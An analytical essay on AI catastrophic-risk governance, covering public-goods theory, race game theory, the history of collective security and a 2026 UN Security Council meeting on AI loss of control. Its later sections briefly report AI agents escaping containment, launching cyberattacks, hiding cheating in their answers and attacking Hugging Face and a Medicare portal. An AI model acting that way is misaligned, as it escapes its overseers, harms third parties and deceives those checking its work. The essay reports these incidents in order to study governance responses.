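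The number of actors who could endanger the world by losing control of an AI system depends on how capable that system must be. If only the next generation of frontier models could do such harm, then only a handful of companies in two countries could cause it, at least for now. If a model of last year's standard is enough, anyone who can download one and rent chips could. Evidence from 2026 indicates that such models are good enough for serious crime, but nobody has shown that they could cause a worldwide loss of control.

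### Smallpox, asteroids and sea walls

Whether a few careless developers can undo everyone else's care depends on how the separate efforts combine. Economists have studied this for public goods, which are benefits that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, distinguished three ways in which contributions can combine, and Scott Barrett (2007) applied the idea to world problems in *Why Cooperate?*

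With some goods, countries' contributions simply add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Chile doesn't emit helps the climate as much as a tonne that Poland doesn't emit.

A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each landowner maintains the sea wall in front of his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so a neighbour who builds his wall twice as high has wasted his money. Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link good, because every other country had to stay on guard as long as the virus was circulating in Somalia.

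With a best-shot good, such as asteroid defense, only the largest contribution counts. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. If the United States can deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, Bolivia is safe without doing anything, and a second, less accurate spacecraft adds nothing.

The type of good affects who has to be persuaded. One rich country may have reason enough to pay for asteroid defence alone, because it wants to survive, and other countries are then protected for free. For a weakest-link good, rich countries have to worry about whichever country is furthest behind. Foreign donors, for example, paid about a third of the smallpox campaign's roughly $300 million cost, which was an excellent bargain for them.

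AI safety involves several kinds of public good. A reliable way to find hidden aims in a model would be a best-shot good, because one laboratory could invent it and publish it for everyone else to use. Testing models for faults is closer to a sum of efforts, because more testers find more faults. Keeping every developer from releasing a rogue system is much more like the sea wall.

After one man developed the smallpox vaccine, the world took 181 years to make everyone safe from the disease. Similarly, if a laboratory in London solved alignment tomorrow, people would still be at risk from any developer who hadn't heard about the solution, didn't believe in it or thought it too expensive.

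The comparison with smallpox is too optimistic in one respect, though. Somalia wanted to be rid of the disease but lacked the means, so money and vaccinators were enough. A government that thinks its laboratory is about to win the race to AGI may be fully able to be careful but not want to be. Barrett puts this in a separate category, mutual restraint, in which the benefit exists only because everyone refrains from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Help doesn't produce this restraint, which requires a bargain or a penalty.

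The sea wall analogy is also slightly misleading for AI. A sea wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch, but the danger from AI depends on how powerful the models are as well as how careful each developer is. A developer with very poor safety practices endangers nobody if its model is weak, and several fairly careful developers with powerful models may together pose a serious danger.

### Adding up the risk

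Suppose that n developers are each working on systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and that each has a probability p of losing control of one in a way that harms the whole world. One developer avoids this with probability 1 − p. If the developers' failures are independent of each other, all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1 per cent, five developers give a total risk of 4.9 per cent and fifty give 39.5 per cent. Nobody has measured p, so these numbers only illustrate how the risk grows. Time has the same effect as extra developers. If p is the risk per year, five developers over ten years also give a total risk of 39.5 per cent.

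When developers have different risks, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is the product of each one's chance of avoiding it. If four developers each have a 1 per cent risk and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the total risk is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.8), or about 23 per cent.

| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| One of the careful developers becomes perfect | 22.4% |
| All four careful developers become perfect | 20% |
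| The careless developer halves its risk to 10% | 13.5% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the others | 4.9% |

Removing one percentage point of risk at a careful developer lowers the total risk nearly as much as removing one at the careless developer. The careless developer matters more because it has twenty points to remove instead of one, and the first few are probably easy, since locking the server room takes less work than a breakthrough in alignment.

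To illustrate step 4, suppose the four careful developers are in one country and the fifth is abroad. Even if the home government's regulation removed all risk from its own companies, its people would still face a risk of 20 per cent.

But the careless developer might be a domestic company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare portal came from OpenAI, an American company that Congress can regulate without a treaty. Because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States, American law could probably remove more risk than any other single measure. American policymakers might therefore find step 4 only half true, but for Australia, OpenAI is still a foreign company.

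These results depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that developers fail independently of one another. Laboratories that train models in similar ways may share the same faults. In the extreme case, where all five developers fail together or not at all, the total risk is 1 per cent instead of 4.9, and adding forty-five more developers of the same kind would not change it. This lower risk is less reassuring than it seems, because a failure would leave no developer with a sound system that could help the others.

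Competition also links the developers and increases the risk. If a crowded field leads each of them to skip tests, p rises. With five developers, an increase in p from 1 to 2 per cent would raise the combined risk from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent.

The other assumption is that one failure is enough to harm everyone, which is step 2 again. If defences stopped nine out of ten rogue systems before they did worldwide harm, each developer's risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and fifty developers would together pose a 4.9 per cent risk, the same as five without the defences. If the world could absorb one rogue system and only two at once would overwhelm it, the chance of a catastrophe from five developers at 1 per cent each would be about one in a thousand. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in resilience would therefore use small numbers in the formula and get small risks.

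### Why self-interest is not enough

Developers would bear only part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so self-interest can't be relied on to make them careful enough.

In a simple example, one of ten states is considering a risky AI project. Success is worth 10 to that state, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 500 worth of harm to each of the ten. The state's own expected loss is 1 per cent of 500, or 5. That is less than its gain of 10, so it goes ahead, even though the ten states together expect to lose 50.

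The state has acted without malice and counted its own risk correctly, but it has left out the risk to everyone else. For the state alone, the project is worthwhile if the risk is below 2 per cent. For the world, the limit is 0.2 per cent, because a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 5,000 cancels out the gain of 10. At any risk between those limits, the state has reason to build even though the world should expect a net loss.

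A company may accept even more risk, because its shareholders can lose no more money than they invested. Courts might not be functioning after a global catastrophe, and even if they were, they could not collect damages for it.

In principle, the other nine states could pay this one to abandon its project. It expects to gain 5 from the project, while the others expect to lose 5 each. If each of them paid it 1 to stop, it would have 9 instead of 5, and each of them would be better off by 4. In practice, each would like the other eight to pay. Rewarding a state for not building also gives other states a reason to start projects in the hope of being paid to stop. Bengio's proposal that a treaty should share the benefits of AI avoids some of this, because it rewards countries for keeping to the agreement rather than for making threats.

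### One optimist among many

Even developers who cared about everyone equally could together do too much harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why by considering a group whose members all want what is best and can each act alone. Each member estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains some error. The action happens as soon as one member's estimate is favourable, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

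Suppose that ten laboratories have each trained a model whose publication would, on balance, do harm. Each considers the question honestly but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With thirty laboratories it is 96 per cent. The calculation is the same as the one for accidents, but here someone publishes the weights deliberately and with good intentions. The laboratories that decided against publication cannot reverse it.

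Bostrom and his co-authors recommend what they call a principle of conformity, under which members defer to the group in such cases, for instance by discussion or a vote. If the ten laboratories published only when at least six were in favour, and their errors were still independent, they would publish by mistake about once in 7,000 times. A laboratory can also partly correct for its own error without a vote, by recognising that if nine others with the same information have held back, its judgment in favour of publishing is probably wrong.

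Deferring to the group can also block useful actions. If any member can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. For example, if ten governments each had a veto over publishing a safety method, one nervous government could keep it from the rest. Voting also helps much less when everyone makes the same mistake, which could happen among laboratories that rely on the same experts.

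### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The examples so far have involved only one state with a risky project. When several states have one, each state's best choice can depend on what the others choose, which makes the situation a problem in game theory.

In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate cells. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) gives typical payoffs. If both keep quiet, each gets 3. If both inform, each gets 1. If only one informs, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever his partner does, a suspect does better by informing, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore inform and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping quiet.

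Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing corresponds to informing on the other prisoner and restraint to staying silent. An essay on China-US Focus applies the dilemma to China and the United States, and blames Washington's change of policy from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas" after Donald Trump returned to office. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, appeals to common interest will fail, because each government may understand that both would gain from restraint and still race.

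Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, an agreement on restraint would not need the threat of punishment, because each state would want to keep it.

In the example of the ten states, either side could be right, depending on how dangerous the projects are. Suppose each state has a project worth 10 to it, and a disaster would still mean a loss of 500 for every state. A disaster can happen only once, so the tenth project adds less danger when the other nine might already cause it.

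| Risk of each project | A builder's extra expected loss if nobody else builds | The same if the other nine build | Best choice for each state | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.6 | Build, whatever the others do | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.2% | 11.0 | 9.0 | Do as the others do | Stag hunt |
| 3% | 15.0 | 11.4 | Hold back, whatever the others do | No dilemma |

At 1 per cent, a state always loses less by building than the 10 it gains, so all ten build, and each expects to end up about 38 worse off than if none had built. At 3 per cent, a state always loses more than 10 by building, so every state holds back out of self-interest.

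The stag hunt falls in between. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if he expects the other to. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. The gains from cooperation they describe include preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

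Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at a fraction of a per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, or thinks it is. One that agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has no reason to race, since the winner would die with everyone else. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the payoffs determine which game two AI powers are playing, and so how likely they are to cooperate. Those payoffs depend on what governments believe, so better evidence about the danger could change the game even if nobody's values changed.

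But the table leaves out the fear of coming second. Suppose that a state which holds back while the others build loses a further 20, because the others can then dominate it. At a risk of 3 per cent, it still holds back if nobody else builds, because building would add 15 to its expected losses and gain it only 10. If the others do build, holding back forgoes the gain of 10 and loses another 20, while building adds only 11.4 to its expected losses, so it builds. Fear of domination turns a game in which restraint was always best into a stag hunt.

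This is probably the most realistic version for the United States and China, if both take the danger seriously. An argument for restraint must show that each side has good reason to think the other is holding back. Showing that both prefer mutual restraint isn't enough, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Martin and Kelly's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, accordingly argues that states can constrain frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

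Even a true prisoner's dilemma is not hopeless if the players meet again. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies a standard result about repeated games to the race for AGI. A player who cheats today gains at once but loses the other's cooperation afterwards. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. Cooperation can last if

δ ≥ (cheating − cooperation) ÷ (cheating − punishment),

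where each word is the payoff per round. With Levinson's numbers this is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5. Two governments that care at least half as much about next year as about this year can keep a truce going, because each knows that cheating would end it.

Young's proof assumes that everyone sees all cheating, although his model elsewhere gives an audit only an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If a cheat has an 80 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and receives the full 5 until then, the required weight rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56, so fairly good inspection is nearly as useful as perfect inspection. Poor inspection is much less useful, since a 20 per cent chance of detection raises the required weight to 0.83.

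A more serious difficulty is that the race for AGI may not have many rounds. If one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage by cheating once, the other would have no chance to punish it afterwards. Repeated rounds can deter cheating if progress is gradual and cheating gains only a few months' lead. But if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could pull ahead suddenly, an agreement would have to stop the cheating before it gave one side a decisive advantage.

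The two sides are not equally placed either, and the size of the gap affects how dangerous the race is. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is, because both sides can then reach the technology at about the same time and keep the balance of power. Without a truce, a close race is especially dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to go faster and the winner's caution decides whether there is a disaster. A team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win. In the model, additional teams can increase the danger, and so can knowing how far along the rivals are, so openness alone may not make the race safer.

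It is unclear whether the AI race is close. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind the best American models on public tests, but the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. An agreement that froze both sides where they stand would suit Washington better than Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it wants a mutual deal. Such threats, like threats to sabotage a rival's project, might make restraint more attractive to China, but they might also confirm its suspicion that the United States really wants to keep it behind.

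Competition between companies can also make restraint difficult. In September 2026, after the heads of rival AI companies had called for restraint, Connor Martin explained in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) why their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A company that pauses alone loses customers to the ones that don't. Its government could solve this problem among domestic companies by binding them all at once, without waiting for any foreign power. But it would still need some assurance from other countries that the customers, the engineers and the danger won't move there.

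## What collective security means and what it has required

The remedy in step 5, collective security, comes from attempts to prevent war. In Sharp's (2013) history of the idea, its two key commitments are that members will not use force against one another and that they will act together, ultimately by force, against any member that does. Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, add that members act under rules and methods agreed beforehand. Passers-by who chase a thief are acting collectively, but they have no such arrangement and might not help next time.

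The idea of collective security is much older than the term, which came into use in the 1930s. In ancient Greece, the members of a religious association called the Delphic Amphictyony swore not to destroy any member city and to take revenge on any member that broke the oath. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a union of European states whose senate could order war against a disobedient member. Frederick II of Prussia mocked the plan because it lacked Europe's consent.

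In both schemes, the possible offender is one of the members, and the members write the rules without knowing which one. This distinguishes collective security from several arrangements that people often confuse with it.

### Alliances, common security and concerts

If ten shopkeepers on one street promise to help each other against burglars from another part of town, they have collective defence. NATO works like this. Under Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each then takes whatever action it thinks necessary. The allies invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

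The shopkeepers would have collective security if all ten promised to stop any one of them who robbed another. NATO offers its members little protection of this kind from each other. In 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there that Greece's military rulers had backed, and the two allies came close to war. NATO had no procedure for deciding which ally was in the wrong and acting against it. Still, people have long blurred collective security with collective defense. *Collective Security* (1954) noted that the term originally meant the system of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, but had lately come to cover NATO too.

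Suppose instead that two of the shopkeepers hate each other but share a wooden wall, so they agree that neither will store petrol. This is common security, which requires restraint between rivals but doesn't require anyone to promise to punish anyone else. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made the term well known in its 1982 report, *Common Security*. The report argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could no longer make themselves safe at each other's expense, because a nuclear war would ruin both. It also proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip of central Europe 150 kilometres deep on each side of the line between the blocs.

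In a concert, the most powerful states meet and decide matters for everyone. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to consult regularly after they defeated Napoleon in 1815, and France joined them later. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, writes that this Concert of Europe worked fairly well until 1823, but barely functioned after that and collapsed with the Crimean War. Its members cooperated only as long as that suited each of them, and smaller countries had to accept what they decided.

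Woodrow Wilson, the American president who championed the League, meant it to be the opposite of the Concert. According to RAND, Franklin Roosevelt later used the Concert as a guide when he designed the UN Security Council. The UN therefore mixes the two models, and Ruggie (1995) describes it as collective security based on a concert.

### What has to be true for it to work

Inis Claude, an American political scientist, did much of the most important work on collective security. He sympathised with the idea, but he thought it fair to call the theory unrealistic because it needed so many things to be true at once. The main conditions that he and later writers identified are:

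- Agreement: members agree on which acts break the rules. The UN did not produce even a tentative definition of aggression until 1974.
- Identification: they can tell who broke the rules. Historians still argue about who was responsible for the First World War.
- Indivisible peace: they believe that an attack far away endangers them too. Canada's delegate told the League in 1924 that his country was "a fire-proof house far from inflammable material".
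- Costs: they will give up trade, money or soldiers for a country that may mean little to them.
- Strength: together they far outweigh any offender.

The last condition depends on how power is spread. If six members are equally strong and one attacks another, the other five outweigh it easily. If one member has half of the total strength, the rest can at best match it, and their promise to restrain it means little. peixian's *Claude*, a set of notes on an essay by Inis Claude, lists further requirements: several great powers of similar strength, universal membership, large-scale disarmament, and economies that depend on one another. Economic dependence matters because sanctions do little harm to a country that grows its own food and makes its own weapons.

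Members must also trust one another before any attack happens. A small country that gives up its alliances and relies on the other members' promise to defend it will be in great danger if they break that promise. If it suspects that they will, it will keep its alliances, and its neighbours may then feel less safe and keep theirs.

Critics sometimes object that collective security is feasible only where nobody needs it, because it requires states that already accept the existing order. Mearsheimer also rejects the theory, but he calls this objection unfair because the system needs most states to renounce conquest and exists to deal with the few that don't. He doubts, however, that it could handle more than two aggressive great powers at once.

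### The Security Council's powers

The League of Nations left each government to decide whether to use force against an aggressor. Article 10 of its covenant committed members to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. When Woodrow Wilson insisted on it, his British colleague Robert Cecil asked, "Yes, but do any of us mean it?" Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the covenant was considered to have committed an act of war against all the others, who were to cut off trade with it. But the League could only recommend military action, and by 1926 the British Foreign Office had accepted that members did not have to join in sanctions either.

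The UN's founders gave more power to a central body, the Security Council. Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out how the Council can respond to threats to peace. Under Article 39, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for temporary measures, such as a ceasefire, under Article 40. Article 41 lets it order members to cut off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If the Council considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces, even if it hasn't tried sanctions first. States keep their right to defend themselves until the Council has acted.

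The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. An important decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting no. Ruggie notes that this lets the permanent members use the system while preventing anyone from using it against them. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia vetoed it.

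The UN's version of collective security is incomplete because the veto exempts the strongest states. But the veto also helps keep those states in the organisation. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy all left. Without a veto, the Security Council could also vote to fight a nuclear-armed country, which might cause a much larger disaster than the one it was trying to stop.

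The founders also expected the Council to have troops on call. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements promising forces and facilities. In 1947, the military chiefs of the permanent members drafted 41 articles on how this would work but agreed on only 25, according to doc.surf's *chapter vii of the united nations charter*. No government has signed an Article 43 agreement. Instead, the Council authorises willing countries to fight on its behalf, so each government still decides whether to send soldiers.

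### Four tests

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off a small explosion on a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the Japanese army used it as an excuse to occupy the region. China appealed to the League. Other governments could not easily tell who was at fault, because Japan had legitimate interests in Manchuria and they learned only later that the Japanese had staged the explosion. The League sent a commission, and its assembly condemned Japan's conduct in February 1933, seventeen months after the explosion. It did not impose economic sanctions, on the ground that Japan had never declared war. Overy's *Multilateral Relations and Security Crises in the 1930s* puts more weight on self-interest, since Britain and France did not want to endanger their trade in Asia. Japan kept Manchuria and left the League.

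Italy was clearly the aggressor when it invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in early October 1935. The League named it as such on 7 October, and four days later delegates from 51 countries voted for economic sanctions. But Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, so they avoided the measures most likely to work, such as stopping oil exports to Italy or closing the Suez Canal to it. Their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Mussolini parts of Abyssinia and dropped the plan only when it leaked and the public protested. Italy annexed Abyssinia in May 1936, and the League then ended its sanctions.

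British voters may have been more willing than their government to accept the burdens of collective security. Millions of people answered a private ballot in 1935, and Sharp reports that 94 per cent of them supported economic and other non-military measures against an aggressor. About 74 per cent supported military measures if necessary. These figures probably overstate public support, because a campaign group that supported the League ran the ballot.

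The Security Council's first big test came when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union would normally have vetoed any response, but it was boycotting the Council because the new Communist government in Beijing had not received China's seat. The Council recommended that members help South Korea, and on 7 July it asked them to put their forces under American command. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, most of them American. The Council lost its role after the Soviet delegate returned in August 1950 and could again veto its decisions. China entered the war after the American-led forces had advanced deep into North Korea. The war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun, and South Korea survived.

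Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 came closest to meeting all the conditions. One UN member had seized all of another, and the Security Council demanded the same day that Iraq withdraw. Within a week, it had banned nearly all trade with Iraq. In November, it authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. An American-led coalition then freed Kuwait in about six weeks of fighting. The United States supplied most of the troops, but other governments paid about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion in costs.

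It is less clear that the coalition's members fought because they thought peace was indivisible. Kuwait and its neighbour Saudi Arabia had a great deal of oil. Hendrickson's *The Ethics of Collective Security* (1993) argues that a large coalition does not prove agreement about the aggressor, because smaller countries may join to avoid offending a powerful partner. The United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's debt after Egypt joined, and cut aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the use of force.

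| Condition | Manchuria, 1931 | Abyssinia, 1935 | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Slow and partial | Yes | Only while the Soviet Union was absent | Yes |
| Identification | Disputed for months | Yes, within days | Yes | Yes |
| Indivisible peace | No | Weak, since Germany worried Britain and France more | Yes for Washington, which feared Communist attacks elsewhere | Partly, with oil as another motive |
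| Costs | Refused | Limited sanctions only | Accepted, mostly by the United States | Accepted, with some inducements |
| Strength | Doubtful without American help | Yes, if Britain had used its navy | Enough to save the South, but not to defeat China | Yes |
| Result | Japan kept Manchuria | Italy conquered Abyssinia | South Korea survived | Kuwait regained its independence |

Abyssinia is the most damaging case for collective security, because the League's members knew what had happened, agreed that it was wrong and probably had the strength to stop it, but were unwilling to make the sacrifices required. In both of the more successful cases, the United States had its own reasons to lead, and the offender was not a great power. Lagon, in *The Illusions of Collective Security*, quotes a rule that the victors of a great conflict briefly agree and can mistake their coalition for a concern with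 world order. The rule also explains the timing of the Kuwait war, since the Cold War was ending in 1990 and the Soviet Union wanted good relations with Washington.

Four famous crises are a small sample, though, and they leave out less famous successes, such as the League getting Greek troops to withdraw from Bulgaria after a border incident in 1925. Historians also can't easily count the wars that governments decided not to start because they feared a joint response.

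### The dispute between realists and supporters

Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) gives three reasons for the revival of interest in collective security: the victory in Kuwait, the end of the Cold War balance of power, and the preferences of President Clinton's advisers. Mearsheimer wrote his 1994 article against this optimism about collective security. He is a realist, meaning he thinks that states compete for power because no higher authority protects them.

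His main objection is that the theory does not explain how states that fear one another would come to trust one another. The theory's supporters accept that some states will turn aggressive, since otherwise nobody would need the system. But if any state might do so, each has a reason to keep its own weapons and allies.

Mearsheimer also lists nine practical requirements, several of which go beyond Inis Claude's main conditions. Governments would have to punish their friends, and he finds it hard to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel. They would have to accept help from old enemies. They would have to turn each local war into an international one, even when containing it seemed safer, and give up much of their freedom to debate whether to fight. They would also have to act quickly, because a promise of rescue several months after conquest would not reassure a threatened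 country much. The United States took more than six months to assemble the coalition for Kuwait.

In *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995), Charles and Clifford Kupchan replied that John Mearsheimer had attacked only the ideal version of collective security, in which every member must respond automatically to every attack. They use the term for a range of arrangements, from that ideal to a concert of major powers that decides informally what to do. In their view, even a modest version is better than leaving each state to look after itself, because a government planning an attack has to expect a larger coalition against it. Regular meetings also help peaceful states recognise each other and notice an aggressive one early, so trust can grow out of the system and does not have to exist beforehand. If the wider coalition fails to appear, the states in most danger can still form an alliance,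 as they would have done anyway.

They did set their own conditions, requiring that no state be too strong for the others to restrain together and that the major powers have compatible views of an acceptable international order.

Part of this dispute is over the definition of collective security. Mearsheimer sees a concert as great powers following their own interests, so he takes its successes as support for realism, while the Kupchans see it as a practical form of collective security. They also disagree on substance, about whether a failed attempt at collective security leaves states worse off than if they had never tried.

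The Abyssinian case supports Mearsheimer on that point. The sanctions were too weak to save the country but strong enough to anger Italy, which then moved towards Germany. Sharp writes that Britain and France had neither enforced collective security nor ensured a balance of power. But firm alliances were not safe either. Overy notes that historians usually give the alliances of 1914 a major part in turning a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a world war. So the record is strong evidence against relying on an automatic response from every state, but much weaker evidence against the looser arrangement that the Kupchans defend.

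Walt (2025), in *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, writes that the traditional version of collective security cannot be dead because "it was never alive". Charles Kupchan and the American diplomat Richard Haass have argued for a global concert of major powers, as Aspenia Online reports.

### Threats without an aggressor

Article 39 of the UN Charter covers any "threat to the peace", and the Charter does not define that term. The Security Council can therefore use its powers even when no state has attacked another, and since the end of the Cold War it has done so in response to civil wars, terrorism and disease.

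*A More Secure World*, published in December 2004, made the broadest case for collective security. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had commissioned the report from a High-level Panel of sixteen former leaders and officials after the split over the invasion of Iraq. It defined a threat to international security as any event or process that kills people on a large scale, or greatly reduces their chances in life, and undermines states. It named six groups of threats: war between states, conflict within them, poverty together with disease and environmental damage, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, and organised crime. It argued that states should act collectively because these threats cross borders and make one another worse, so even the strongest state cannot protect itself alone.

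The panel could only make recommendations. In 2005, governments agreed to create a Peacebuilding Commission, which helps countries avoid falling back into civil war, and they accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes. They did not adopt the panel's tests for when the Council should authorise force, or agree on which countries should join an enlarged Council. The wide definition also has a drawback, because if poverty, civil war and smuggling are all threats to everyone, a government asked to act on one can always say that it is busy with another.

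The Council had already taken more binding action on one of these threats. In early 2004, the world learned that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties mainly restricted governments, and private smugglers could work from countries with weak laws. On 28 April, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII.

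Resolution 1540 requires every state to refuse help to terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must outlaw such activity, enforce the law, account for and guard dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports. Smugglers look for the country with the weakest controls, so prevention is close to a weakest-link good. The resolution therefore applies even to countries that have never had such weapons. A committee collects reports and matches governments that need help with others that offer it.

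More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report, and many have passed new laws. The committee's reviews have found large gaps, especially in controls on biological materials. A government can report a good law and have no inspectors to enforce it. The Council has never punished a state solely for failing to carry out the resolution. Nobody can show how many attacks the resolution has prevented, but it gave every country a legal duty that many had lacked. Some governments objected that fifteen countries had made a law for everyone else, which they thought should be done by treaty.

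Treating disease as a security threat went further from the original idea, because there was no human offender. On 18 September 2014, when Ebola had killed about 2,600 people in West Africa, the Council adopted Resolution 2177 and called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The resolution, sponsored by more than 130 countries, asked governments to send medical staff, field hospitals and supplies, and to lift general travel and border restrictions on the affected countries. It also asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving those countries, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to speed up their own response.

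The resolution's requests were not binding. Australia and Canada stopped issuing most visas to people from the affected countries the following month and faced no penalty. But aid increased greatly, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission the day after the vote. More than 11,000 people died before the epidemic ended, far fewer than some forecasts had suggested. The resolution was only partly responsible for the lower toll. The United States had announced two days before the vote that it would send about 3,000 troops to help, and changes in local burial practices also slowed the spread.

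The permanent members of the Security Council had no serious disagreement over Ebola. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the United States and China argued over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization, and the Council did not adopt one until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic. The resolution mainly demanded a ceasefire in the world's wars.

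## How far AI meets the conditions for collective security

The UN Security Council is the only body that can order every country to act against a threat to peace, so its debates are a good indication of whether governments see AI as such a threat. The Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and another in September 2025. The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

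### The meeting of September 2026

France presided over the Council that month and convened the meeting. It argued that AI was the Council's business because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Council had accepted similar reasoning in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But this argument is about misuse, and a rogue system fits the Council's earlier work less well because it could cause harm that nobody intended.

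Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that over the summer AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. Because no country can contain the risks alone, he wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. He also rejected the companies' excuse that they are trapped in a race, and said they could slow down if they chose. This argument is more convincing if all the companies slow down together than if one does so alone.

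Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both asked for common standards. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He wanted agreed ways to measure what models can do, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of power grids and similar systems about new weaknesses. His reason was that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and misuse and ways for states to check one another's commitments. "No leader, no company and no nation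 can manage this alone," he said, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said after OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". Xinhua reports that he meant AI's power is unevenly divided, both between attackers and defenders and between a handful of companies or countries and everybody else. His staff had defended the company with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. He therefore wanted wider use of open-source AI and a rule making companies share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery and fear drive decisions. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so he has an interest in promoting open-source AI, but his company's experience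 shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders.

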